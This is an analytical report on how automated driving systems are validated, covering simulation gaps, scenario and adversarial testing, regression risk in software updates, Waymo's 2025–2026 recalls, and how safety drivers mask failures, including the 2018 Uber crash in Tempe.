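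Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how much differences between simulation and reality matter. They drove a small robotic car around an indoor track with obstacles and repeated the runs in a detailed simulation of the same car and track. In a third setup, the real car drove while software inserted simulated objects into its sensor data. They tested a modular system, with separate software for detecting obstacles, planning and control, and an end-to-end system.

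| Failed runs | Real car | Simulation | Simulated objects in real sensor data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, difficult course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end system, difficult course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator overstated the car's real performance in two of these comparisons and understated it in the other, so a fixed safety margin wouldn't have corrected its results. When the researchers gave the modular system the true positions of the obstacles, all eight real runs succeeded. The simulated tests had therefore failed to reveal errors in how the car detected obstacles. On an easier course, every run succeeded in every setup, so comparing only those runs would have made the simulator look accurate.

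These are small samples from a toy-sized car. If the true failure rates were equal, a result as lopsided as four in eight against none in eight would still occur about 8% of the time. Under the same assumption, the five-to-nothing result would occur less than 1% of the time. A commercial simulator is presumably much better than this one, but its developer needs the same kind of comparison to know.

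Such comparisons are less common than they should be. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl et al., 2026) reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. Of these, 179 proposed ways to reduce the differences. Only 61 measured more than one of sensor accuracy, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes.

Making a simulator's images more realistic may not change a single test result, but a small timing error can turn a near miss into a crash. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to run matching tests in simulation and reality and publish how many the car passed in both, failed in both, passed only in simulation, and passed only in reality. A release board most needs to see how many it passed only in simulation.

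### Checking a simulator against the road

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) show one way to make the comparison. They used simulation to choose test cases, then ran those cases with a real self-driving car on a track. This makes good use of scarce track time. The method would be worse at finding false passes if engineers ran only the simulated failures on the track, because they also need to test cases that looked safe in simulation.

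A team can also compare failure rates. Zhao and colleagues give an invented example in which a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones (2.25%). The team wants 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, but has only about 83%. It doubles the simulated tests to 4,000, finds 102 near misses, and reaches 91%. The team then improves the simulator, gets 58 near misses in 2,000 tests, and just reaches 95%.

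With the simulator approved, the team runs 50,000 tests and estimates a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2.7% to 3.0%. This interval applies only to the simulated car. The team has shown only that the simulated and real rates agree to within two percentage points, so the real rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 5%. Another million simulated tests would narrow the interval but would not make the simulator more accurate.

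Equal rates can also hide different failures. The real car might have its near misses with cyclists and the simulated one with lorries. Near misses are common in this example, but serious crashes are so rare that 500 road scenarios would probably contain none. A simulator in which the car never crashed would then match the road results for serious crashes perfectly. Zhao and colleagues accept both limits and say that trust in a simulator also has to come from evidence about its physics and how carefully its developers built it.

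### Autoware at Mcity

Liu and colleagues gave Autoware, an open-source driving system, two very different tests in simulation. The first had 14 scenarios, built like the cut-in described earlier, which represent 71.5% of crashes in the urban conditions they studied. Autoware passed six of them. It avoided pedestrians at a crosswalk in all 50 cases, but hit pedestrians who crossed elsewhere in 26 out of 33. In one of those collisions, the pedestrian was nearly 15 metres away at the start, and Autoware braked too late and too gently. When an oncoming vehicle drifted into its lane, Autoware crashed in all 51 cases.

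In the second test, which had no script, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity among vehicles whose behaviour varied from lap to lap. Crashes are rare in ordinary traffic, so the researchers made dangerous moves by other drivers far more common and gave the resulting crashes less weight. If a move is 1,000 times as common in the simulation as on the road, a crash it causes counts as one thousandth of a crash. This method, called importance sampling, gave an estimate of 3.01 × 10⁻³ crashes per mile, or one every 332 miles, which is about 1,000 times the human rate.

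The open traffic also exposed faults that the scripted scenarios had not shown. When another car edged into a small roundabout at a particular position relative to Autoware, Autoware froze while trying to plan a new path. Its developers fixed the bug after Liu and colleagues reported it. In another case, Autoware had a green light but stopped in the middle of a junction. Its prediction software didn't account for the red light facing a car on the cross street, so it predicted that the car would keep going. Yet Autoware had passed all 40 traffic-signal cases in the first test. The testers hadn't known about this fault, though the developers' manual already listed it as a limitation.

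Autoware failed eight of the 14 scenarios, so the tests were not theatre here. They would have become much less informative if its developers had repaired those eight failures and presented the new result as proof of safety, because the roundabout bug could have remained after all those repairs.

The reliability of Autoware's simulated crash rate depends on how realistic the simulated traffic is. Human drivers in the simulation crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the 3.00 in Michigan's records, and the mix of crash types was similar too. But this doesn't show that people would react to an automated car as the simulated drivers did. Even if the crash rate were off by a factor of ten, Autoware would still be far worse than a person, but for a car about as safe as a person, an error that large would determine whether it looked safer or more dangerous. Liu and colleagues note that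 Autoware may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's, so its result isn't evidence about them.

The researchers also tested a Tesla running Full Self-Driving software on the real track, and it passed all ten cases they tried. By the zero-failure rule, ten passes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%. Liu and colleagues present the result only as a demonstration that the method works on a real car.

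### What scenario tests can prove

Zhao and colleagues show that whether tests aimed at dangerous situations find more faults than ordinary driving depends on where the fault is. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 tests, either spread evenly over 100 types of scenario or drawn at random from ordinary driving. There is one fault, which affects only one type of scenario and causes a failure in 1% of cases of that type.

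| Share of ordinary driving made up by the faulty type | Chance that evenly spread tests find the fault | Chance that random driving finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% | 63% |
| 5% | 63% | 99% |

Scenario tests do better than ordinary driving when the dangerous type of situation is rare on the road, and worse when it is common. Targeted tests can beat both if the engineers guess correctly where the fault is, but if they guess wrong, most of the tests cover situations the car already handles.

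One team can find more faults than another and still remove less risk. In a study of large IBM software systems, Edward Adams found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. If a scenario team repaired 50 of those and a road team repaired one bug that caused a failure about once in five years, the road team would have removed 20 times as much risk.

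Test suites and simulators have no agreed stopping point. Song and colleagues interviewed nine testers, who used coverage figures, mileage targets and requirements to decide when to stop. Some also relied on experience when the stopping point was unclear, and time and money affected how much they tested. None reported an established way to tell when scenarios were comprehensive or realistic enough. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts, but if a good stopping rule existed, at least one of them would probably have mentioned it.

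Zhao and colleagues would stop testing when the residual risk, the estimated chance of failure in a random scenario from ordinary driving, is low enough. Li and colleagues instead want developers to build driving systems that behave consistently, so that one hard test can stand in for many easier ones. They think strong guarantees are impossible until developers do this.

The statistical approach works on existing cars, because even an inconsistent car has a failure rate that a random sample can estimate. But the sample has to be enormous when failures are very rare, which is why developers turned to scenarios. Consistency would reduce the number of tests, though Li and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee it in an end-to-end system.

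### Searching for failures on purpose

Developers use adversarial search to look for faults beyond a fixed list of test scenarios. An algorithm changes a scenario, runs it, measures how close the car came to crashing, and uses the result to choose the next change. Anthony Corso, a Stanford researcher quoted in Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), compares it to a video game played in reverse, in which the player wins by making the car crash.

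*Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes several ways to search for scenarios in which the car fails. Genetic algorithms combine and mutate the most dangerous scenarios found so far. Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are likely to happen. Other methods train simulated drivers to exploit the car's weaknesses. Because these searches adapt to each new version of the car, they should keep finding new faults for longer than a fixed test suite.

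The number of crashes a testing tool finds can be misleading. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 crashes found by a tool called AV-Fuzzer. The other simulated vehicles were at fault in 151 of them. Another tool, DoppelTest, produced 52 crashes, but only four were distinct, and the rest differed just in objects irrelevant to the car's driving.

Li and colleagues would settle whether the car is to blame for a crash by making the other vehicles obey the traffic rules. That is too lenient on the car, because real drivers run stop signs. Liu and colleagues treated it as a weakness that Autoware took its right of way even when other drivers plainly weren't going to stop. Waymo's comparison with an attentive human is a reasonable compromise, because it excuses the car only from crashes that such a person couldn't have avoided.

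A search that finds no failures, like any passed test, should raise confidence in the car only to the extent that the search would have found a failure if there were one. A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that the car lacks a certain kind of fault can be 91% confident after an empty result if the search finds such faults 90% of the time, but only 56% confident if it finds them 20% of the time. Corso says that confidence grows the longer a search goes on without finding a failure, but running the weaker search for another month won't help much if it keeps returning to the same part of the search space.

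Different search methods can find very different numbers of failures in the same driving system. *Dynasto* (2026) reports a test of two driving systems in a highway simulator, first with a trained adversary alone and then with the adversary and a genetic algorithm that varied the starting positions. The combination found 60% to 70% more valid failures. The adversary alone had therefore missed about four in ten of the failures that the combination found, and nobody knows how many both searches missed.

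Developers can measure how well a search finds faults by planting known ones, as they can with a test suite. Without such a measurement, a search that finds nothing could mean that the car is very safe or that the search is very poor. In 2022, Corso and his colleagues were not ready to rely for formal approval on any of the tools they surveyed. Even a strong search is limited to situations the simulator can represent. If the simulator has no articulated buses, the search can't reveal that the car ignores the back half of one, however long it runs.

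## How software updates and repairs undo earlier evidence

Engineers change the software to fix faults that a test or a search exposes, to add cities, and to replace old methods with better ones. After every change, the car is slightly different from the one the developer tested. A change can introduce a regression, which is a failure in behaviour that used to be correct, and it can appear in a part of the driving that nobody meant to touch.

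### Why a change can break behaviour that already worked

Engineers can often look up what else uses a line of hand-written code before changing it, but they can't do this for a neural network. The network stores what it has learned in a huge set of shared numbers, called parameters, and training on new examples changes many of them at once. Because training reduces the average error, the model can get worse in some situations as long as it improves more in others. The targeted training described earlier, for example, fixed a driving model's behavior in some hard scenes and broke it in others.

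Improving one part of an automated driving system (ADS) can make the whole car worse, because each part uses the output of the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planning software makes way for a bus whenever there is more than a 50% chance that the car is blocking it. For a stopped school bus, the old prediction software estimates that chance at 30%, so the car stays where it is. The new prediction software is more accurate for vehicles in general, but its estimate for this bus is 60%. The car now drives past the school bus, even though the planner's code has not changed and the prediction software does better on its own tests. The car had waited only because the old estimate was below 50%, which the developers may not have known.

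Small risks of this kind add up. If a car has 1,000 separate behaviours and an update has a 0.1% chance of breaking each one, the update has a 63% chance of breaking at least one.

Past mileage can't rule out new faults in a software update. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but those miles could not show whether the August release would wait for a school bus.

### What regression tests can catch

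In regression testing, engineers rerun old tests on the new version of the software and check whether anything has got worse. This takes few resources in simulation and works well for common situations. A large test suite will include hundreds of red lights, so it should easily reveal whether a car has stopped obeying them.

Engineers have to compare the old and new versions of the software scenario by scenario, because totals can hide regressions. Suppose the old version fails 100 out of 10,000 scenarios and the new one fails 80. The update may have fixed 20 failures and introduced none, or fixed 60 and introduced 40. Scoring scenarios in groups, as Waymo does, can hide a regression in the same way.

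Random variation also makes regressions hard to detect. If 0.5% of scenarios give a different result whenever engineers rerun the same software, about 50 of the 10,000 results will change even without an update, and engineers can easily miss a real regression among them. If a regression makes the car fail a scenario in only 5% of runs, engineers need to run that scenario about 60 times for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

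The test must also measure the right thing. In Waymo's school bus recall, the cars were stopping or had stopped for the bus, then set off too early. A scenario would have recorded a pass if it ended as soon as the car stopped, or if it counted only collisions and the simulated children stayed on the pavement. To catch the fault, a scenario had to keep the bus there with its lights flashing until the software classified the car as being in the way, and count moving off as a failure.

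### The August 2025 release and stopped school buses

A recall is a US manufacturer's formal notice of a safety defect and its remedy. For an ADS, the remedy is often a software update, so the cars may not need to go to a garage. Waymo filed recall 25E084 on 10 December 2025 for 3,067 vehicles. It covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release replaced it.

Waymo reported to NHTSA that its cars had long included features to keep them from holding up "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The August release changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. The software could now treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on to get out of the way. The fault came from the interaction between the old features and the new prediction method, so both could have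 passed separate tests.

The release reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's stop arm was still out. Waymo's field monitoring detected this, and the company later decided it was the first known case of the fault. In October, Waymo engineers analysing a rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses found the cause. A rise implies that the cars had sometimes done this before the August release, so the regression probably doesn't account for every violation.

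The regulator learned of the problem from media coverage of a car in Atlanta, also on 22 September, and opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car came out of a side street, stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side while students were getting off. That doesn't quite match Waymo's account of a car that slowed to 5 mph, so these may be two events on the same day or two descriptions of one. Waymo doesn't give the exact date its engineers found the cause, so it is unclear whether they did so before the federal investigation began.

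NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The fleet's mileage also helps explain how testing could have missed the fault. Waymo linked 12 citations to it, all between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet drove roughly 16 million miles with the faulty software, or one citation per 1.3 million miles. At that rate, a road test would have needed about 4 million miles for a 95% chance of encountering one such event. The true rate was surely higher, since a citation requires a camera or a police officer. But even if there were ten events for every citation, the test would have needed 400,000 miles, which the whole fleet covers in a day and a half but is a lot of driving to test one software release.

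On 30 October, Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next scheduled release. After what Waymo calls "successful validation", the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The repaired software no longer prioritizes getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus, and it also improves other aspects of how the cars behave around school buses. Waymo's Safety Board decided to conduct a recall on 2 December, after every affected car had received the repair.

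### Violations after the repair

The school district in Austin, Texas, could check whether the repair had worked because it had cameras on all 519 of its buses. According to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Waymo told the district on 5 November that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. The district's lawyer wrote back on 20 November that there had been five more violations since then. He or she demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

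Those five violations are weaker evidence against the repair than they look, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have had the old software. But when Waymo told the district on 5 November that the problem was solved, the rollout had only just begun.

The later violations are more serious for Waymo. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the federal regulator to the company, repeats the district's count of 19 documented incidents. By mid-January, the district had counted 24. If there were about 65 school days before the letter and 25 after it, the rate fell from one violation every 3.4 school days to one every five. At the earlier rate, the district would have expected about seven violations in the second period, and the chance of seeing five or fewer would have been roughly one in four. So the repair may have helped, but the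 district's figures can't show that it did.

One likely reason is that the repair covered only part of the hazard. It dealt with cars that wait for a bus and then wrongly conclude that they are blocking it. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs the district's transport, told School Transportation News that some cars didn't stop for the bus at all, and that others treated it like a stop sign, halting briefly and then moving on. Cars could do either without wrongly concluding that they were blocking the bus. Waymo's own figures are consistent with this, since it linked only 12 citations across all its cities to the recalled fault.

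Human drivers also pass stopped school buses. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 violations a year, or about 40 per school day. Waymo's Safety Board considered how often human drivers do this before it decided on the recall. That comparison is reasonable, but it may not favor Waymo. At one violation every 3.4 school days, Waymo's cars committed about 0.7% of the total. If they made up less than 0.7% of the traffic that met stopped buses, which seems likely for a company with about 3,000 cars spread over several cities, they did worse than other drivers. A proper comparison would use violations per encounter, and in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asks Waymo how many times each car had met a stopped school bus.

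Pickford, an official with the school district's police, told the Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after getting a ticket. Waymo paid its tickets on time, but its cars kept getting more. "The Waymos were not learning," Pickford said. This is a little unfair, because a ticket cannot change how a robotaxi drives until its maker changes the software. But that change then reaches every car, so Waymo ought to be able to do better than human drivers, who each need their own fine.

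### Four hours in a parking lot

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot. Waymo brought two cars, the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers, and they worked for four hours. Hafezizadeh says his staff did everything Waymo asked, and that another two or three violations happened afterwards.

Hafezizadeh describes the day as a test of the software, but a Waymo spokesperson told Fox 7 Austin (*Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*) that it was a "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". If Waymo is right, the day was not a failed test. Recordings of different buses' lights could be very useful for training software to recognise them.

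But the day could have provided very little evidence that the cars were safe. The recalled fault arose when the software misjudged what a bus or another priority vehicle was about to do, not when it failed to see the lights. That judgement depends on the surrounding traffic, which a parking lot doesn't have. A car could recognise all seven buses and still drive past one on a four-lane road with a city bus waiting behind it.

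Four hours is also too short. Suppose each car had approached a bus every two minutes, for a total of 240 approaches, and had made no mistakes. By the zero-failure rule, the cars could still have been failing in about 1.2% of approaches. If Waymo's cars in Austin met 200 stopped school buses on a school day, that failure rate would mean two or three violations a day, more than ten times the number the district was seeing.

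Waymo's validation of the repair, before 5 November, must have been more demanding than this, but the company has said publicly only that it was "successful". Since violations continued, either the tests left out the situations that caused them, or the cars passed tests that included those situations.

### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

One later violation shows what a test of the software alone would miss. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, gives a preliminary account of it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

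At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in an adjacent lane. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed. A remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and there was no crash.

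Here the software had done the right thing up to the moment when it accepted the answer. The November repair seems to have had no bearing on what went wrong, because the car didn't move off to get out of anyone's way. A simulated test would have scored the stop as a success. If it continued as far as the question, somebody would have had to decide what the simulated assistant replied, and a correct reply is the obvious thing to assume. (The weaknesses of remote assistance in general are a separate subject.)

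On 3 December, almost six weeks earlier, NHTSA had already asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around stopped school buses and how anyone decided that a car could proceed. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also looking at the other Austin incidents, including one two days later involving a bus on a route for students with special needs.

### The federal query into the remedy

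On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened a recall query to examine whether the remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, slightly fewer than the recall did. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair.

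The repair may still have made the cars safer. They had the faulty software for about two months, but almost a year passed between the repair and the query, so even much safer cars could have had more incidents in the longer period. NHTSA has kept the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), so outsiders can't calculate a rate.

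Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". If that is right, it is strong evidence that the cars got better. At the rate of one violation every five school days, Austin alone would have produced about 19 in the roughly 95 school days between the end of March and the query. Luck can't explain a drop from 19 to none, although a change in where the cars drive or in how police issue tickets might.

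But the same claim makes the November 2025 repair look worse. If the incidents stopped in March, most of the later ones probably happened within about four months of the repair. More than half of the incidents would then have happened in those four months, and fewer than half in the two months before the repair, so the repair could at best have roughly halved the monthly number. Something Waymo did afterwards seems to have made the bigger difference. During those four months, the defect was listed as remedied in the official record while cars were still passing school buses.

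### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's trouble on freeways has a different origin. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human driver. The affected software goes back to 17 March 2022, whereas the school bus recall covers less than three months of releases. So there is no sign that an update broke something that used to work. The cars had probably never been able to deal reliably with closed lanes, and the problem only became apparent after enough freeway driving.

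On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a planned construction zone. Five more cars did something similar on 19 April. The next day, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began to review the events, and it restricted freeway driving until the company had introduced measures to help the cars detect and respond to closures better.

Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones from an open lane into a closed one where crews were working. Waymo said the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) includes a post from one passenger, who described the car going through cones, swerving around trucks and speeding away from the police.

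The April measures addressed a narrower problem than the one the cars had. In Phoenix, the cars had driven past signs at the entrance to planned work zones, so better information about planned closures would help. In the Bay Area, they were already on an open stretch of freeway and changed lanes into the closure. Even if the software had passed reruns of every Phoenix incident, those tests would not have shown engineers how it would handle a gap between two cones.

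Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided on a recall. This time the remedy was broader. By 29 June every driverless car had new software meant to recognise freeway construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, slow the car down when it might be in one, and improve its response to emergency vehicles there. Waymo also changed its procedures for planned closures and made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered one.

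Waymo wrote in the filing that it "began to resume" freeway driving on 25 June. Press reports, including *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026), put the return about five weeks later. In another report, on 30 July, Barmann wrote that the cars would be back on Bay Area freeways within days. Both dates can be right if Waymo started with a few cars or in other cities, but it did not say in the filing where it resumed or whether the cars carried passengers.

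Waymo's cars began entering closed lanes again in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports from the latest recall documents that this happened eight times between 1 October and 6 November. It happened three more times on 9 November, when cars drove into roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

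California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The DMV said this happened after the restrictions and repairs that followed the events of 18 May. The order lasts until Waymo shows that its corrective action works. According to KQED, it covers testing as well as passenger service, so Waymo may have to gather much of its evidence on tracks, in simulators or in other states.

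By 17 November, Waymo had stopped using freeways across the US. Aguilar Prieto (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* that the company had allowed its cars on freeways in five of its 13 operating areas: the Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Sinkewicz (2026), in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, and Rivers report that Waymo issued two new recalls a few days later. One was for closed freeway lanes, and the other was for cars that did not stay stopped when a police officer signalled them to. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the entire fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo's only remedy for the closed lanes was to keep its cars off freeways while it worked on a permanent one.

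The public record doesn't show why the June remedy seemed to work for a while. From 1 October until 6 November there was an incursion about every five days. At that rate, the nine weeks between the end of July and 1 October should have produced about 14. If there were none, something may have changed around the end of September. The company may have put more cars on freeways, road crews may have closed more lanes, or a new software release may have undone part of the repair, which would make this a regression after all.

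Incursions also come in clusters, with five on one day in April, seven in May and three in November. Because the cars run the same software, when one misreads a closure, the next is likely to misread it too. A quiet month may mean only that their routes had no closures of the kind they misread.

### Flooded roads

Waymo dealt with a third hazard, flooded roads, by restricting where its cars go. On 20 April 2026, an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk was high, in effect shrinking the operational design domain (ODD). It recalled 3,791 vehicles (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). In a letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA (2026) noted that the final remedy was still under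 development and told Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

This repair is more modest than new software, and easier to believe in because nobody has to show that the car can now judge flood water. But it relies on Waymo predicting where floods will occur, so a sudden flood on a road that nobody had marked as risky would still be dangerous.

| Recall | Vehicles | Affected software | What the cars did | Remedy |
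|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E084 (December 2025) | 3,067 | August to November 2025 | Drove on past stopped school buses | New software |
| 26E026 (May 2026) | 3,791 | March 2022 to April 2026 | Slowed for flood water on faster roads but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive |
| 26E035 (June 2026) | 3,871 | March 2022 to May 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions, then new software |
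| 26E086 (November 2026) | 4,488 | Fifth and sixth generations | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving |

The fleet grew by almost half over the period, so some rise in incidents would be normal even if the cars were no worse.

### Waymo's defence of its recalls

Waymo presents these recalls as signs that its safety process works. When it announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in a statement to NPR that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better" (Michigan Public, 2025). After the June freeway recall, a spokesperson told eWeek that the company had voluntarily restricted freeway driving, notified regulators and then decided to file the recall (*Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). Waymo also says that neither the school bus events in the first recall nor the closed-lane events in the latest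 one led to a collision.

Much of this is fair. Field monitoring did pick up the first known school bus event. Waymo restricted its cars on the same day as the flood, and on the day after the seven incursions in May. Recalls are a poor measure of how bad a company is, because a developer that looked less hard for faults would file fewer recalls. The filings are also the reason outsiders know as much as they do about these failures.

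The absence of collisions offers limited reassurance. Austin's school district counted 24 violations by mid-January and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Bot Mutiny, which found no report of a child being hurt in any of them. By the zero-failure rule, 30 violations without a collision are consistent with a risk of up to 10% per violation. For the 11 closed-lane events, the limit is 24%. The real risks are probably far lower because, as Waymo argued in the school bus filing, a car can still brake for people when it is somewhere it shouldn't be. But the district's lawyer described a car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Relying on braking alone would be unwise where the law requires everyone to stop because children are hard to see.

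Waymo was also slower to restrict its cars around school buses than on freeways or near floods. It installed the first repair 44 days after the first known event and kept driving in the meantime. It refused the district's request to stay off the road during school travel hours. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that it still refused when it announced the recall, because it believed the recent updates were enough. The district's request was large, covering more than eight hours a day across the city. Waymo could have offered a smaller restriction, such as avoiding streets with bus stops at those times, but there is no public sign that it did.

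The defence is weakest on repairs. Waymo judged its school bus software good enough in November 2025, its freeway measures after the April incidents, and its freeway software in June 2026. Each time, its cars later repeated much the same dangerous behaviour. These cases are public partly because the repairs fell short, and Waymo has presumably made many successful repairs that nobody wrote about. Still, they are reason enough to treat a claim that a problem is fixed as a prediction to be checked over the next few months.

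None of this shows that Waymo knew its validation was inadequate, so it doesn't support a charge of deliberate theatre. But outsiders can't judge whether the tests were adequate, because Waymo hasn't published them. For its next freeway remedy, Waymo could publish which closures it tested, the number of runs, what counted as a failure, and how many of the tests the June software would have passed. If the June software would have passed nearly all of them, the tests are too easy.

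## How safety drivers and remote assistants hide failures

Safety drivers and remote assistants often prevent harm that a self-driving car's software would have caused. This protects the public, but it also makes the software look better than it is. This overestimate matters most when the developer removes these people or assigns each of them more cars. Less often, they cause failures themselves. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a remote assistant mistakenly sent a correctly stopped car past a school bus.

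### What a supervised test measures

A road test with a safety driver measures how safe the car and the person are together. Suppose one car's software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, and its safety driver corrects 99% of them in time. A second car's software makes one every 100,000 miles, but its safety driver corrects only 90%. Both cars have the same record of about one crash per million miles. Without safety drivers, the first would crash every 10,000 miles and the second every 100,000.

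The driverless car is therefore a different system from the one tested with a safety driver. Waymo tries to account for this by simulating what would have happened if the safety driver had not taken over. This can reveal some hidden failures, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator. It also misses mistakes that happen to cause no harm and that nobody notices, because there is no takeover to simulate.

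### Why supervision can get worse as the software improves

Koopman argues that safety drivers become less reliable as failures become rarer. A driver stays alert if the car tries to leave the road every few minutes, but after weeks without a mistake their attention drifts, and they may respond late or wrongly when the car fails. The most dangerous period is in between, when the software still fails often enough to matter but too rarely to keep the driver alert.

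These invented figures show how the total risk could change, if every mistake that the driver misses causes a crash:

| Miles between dangerous mistakes | Share the safety driver misses | Miles between crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 50,000 |
| 10,000 | 30% | 33,000 |
| 100,000 | 60% | 170,000 |
| 1 million | 80% | 1.25 million |

When the software improves from one mistake per 100 miles to one per 10,000, crashes become three times as common.

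If the software's mistakes become ten times rarer, the total risk rises only if the driver becomes more than ten times as likely to miss one. A driver who misses 2% of mistakes can become at most 50 times as likely to miss one, because that would mean missing all of them. Once the software has improved more than 50-fold, the total risk is therefore lower even if the driver is asleep.

Koopman's curves are hypothetical, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the evidence for its direction is better. In its report on the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, the NTSB cites 1982 research that found people are worse at detecting failures in automation that rarely fails. It also cites evidence of complacency about automation in air traffic control, aviation and the grounding of a passenger ship.

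Koopman concludes that developers should supervise test cars more strictly as the software matures, until the software on its own is nearly as safe as a human driver. Developers can be tempted to relax supervision instead. Uber's self-driving division originally put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. About five months later, one of those cars killed the pedestrian in Tempe.

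### The Tempe crash

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV under the control of Uber's software hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier, when it was travelling at about 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed what the software did with that information:

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified her | Where it predicted she would go |
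|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stay still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stay still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Along the next lane or stay still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stay still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stay still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

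The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so after each switch it treated her as a new object with no known direction of travel. When it classified her as a vehicle or bicycle for a little longer, it assumed she would continue along the lane, although she was walking across it. It also did not treat crossing the road as a likely goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could have worked out such a path from her movements, but only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian.

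The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber didn't want false alarms to make its cars brake violently. Uber expected the operator to take over during that second, but the software gave no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether. It couldn't, so 0.2 seconds before impact the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

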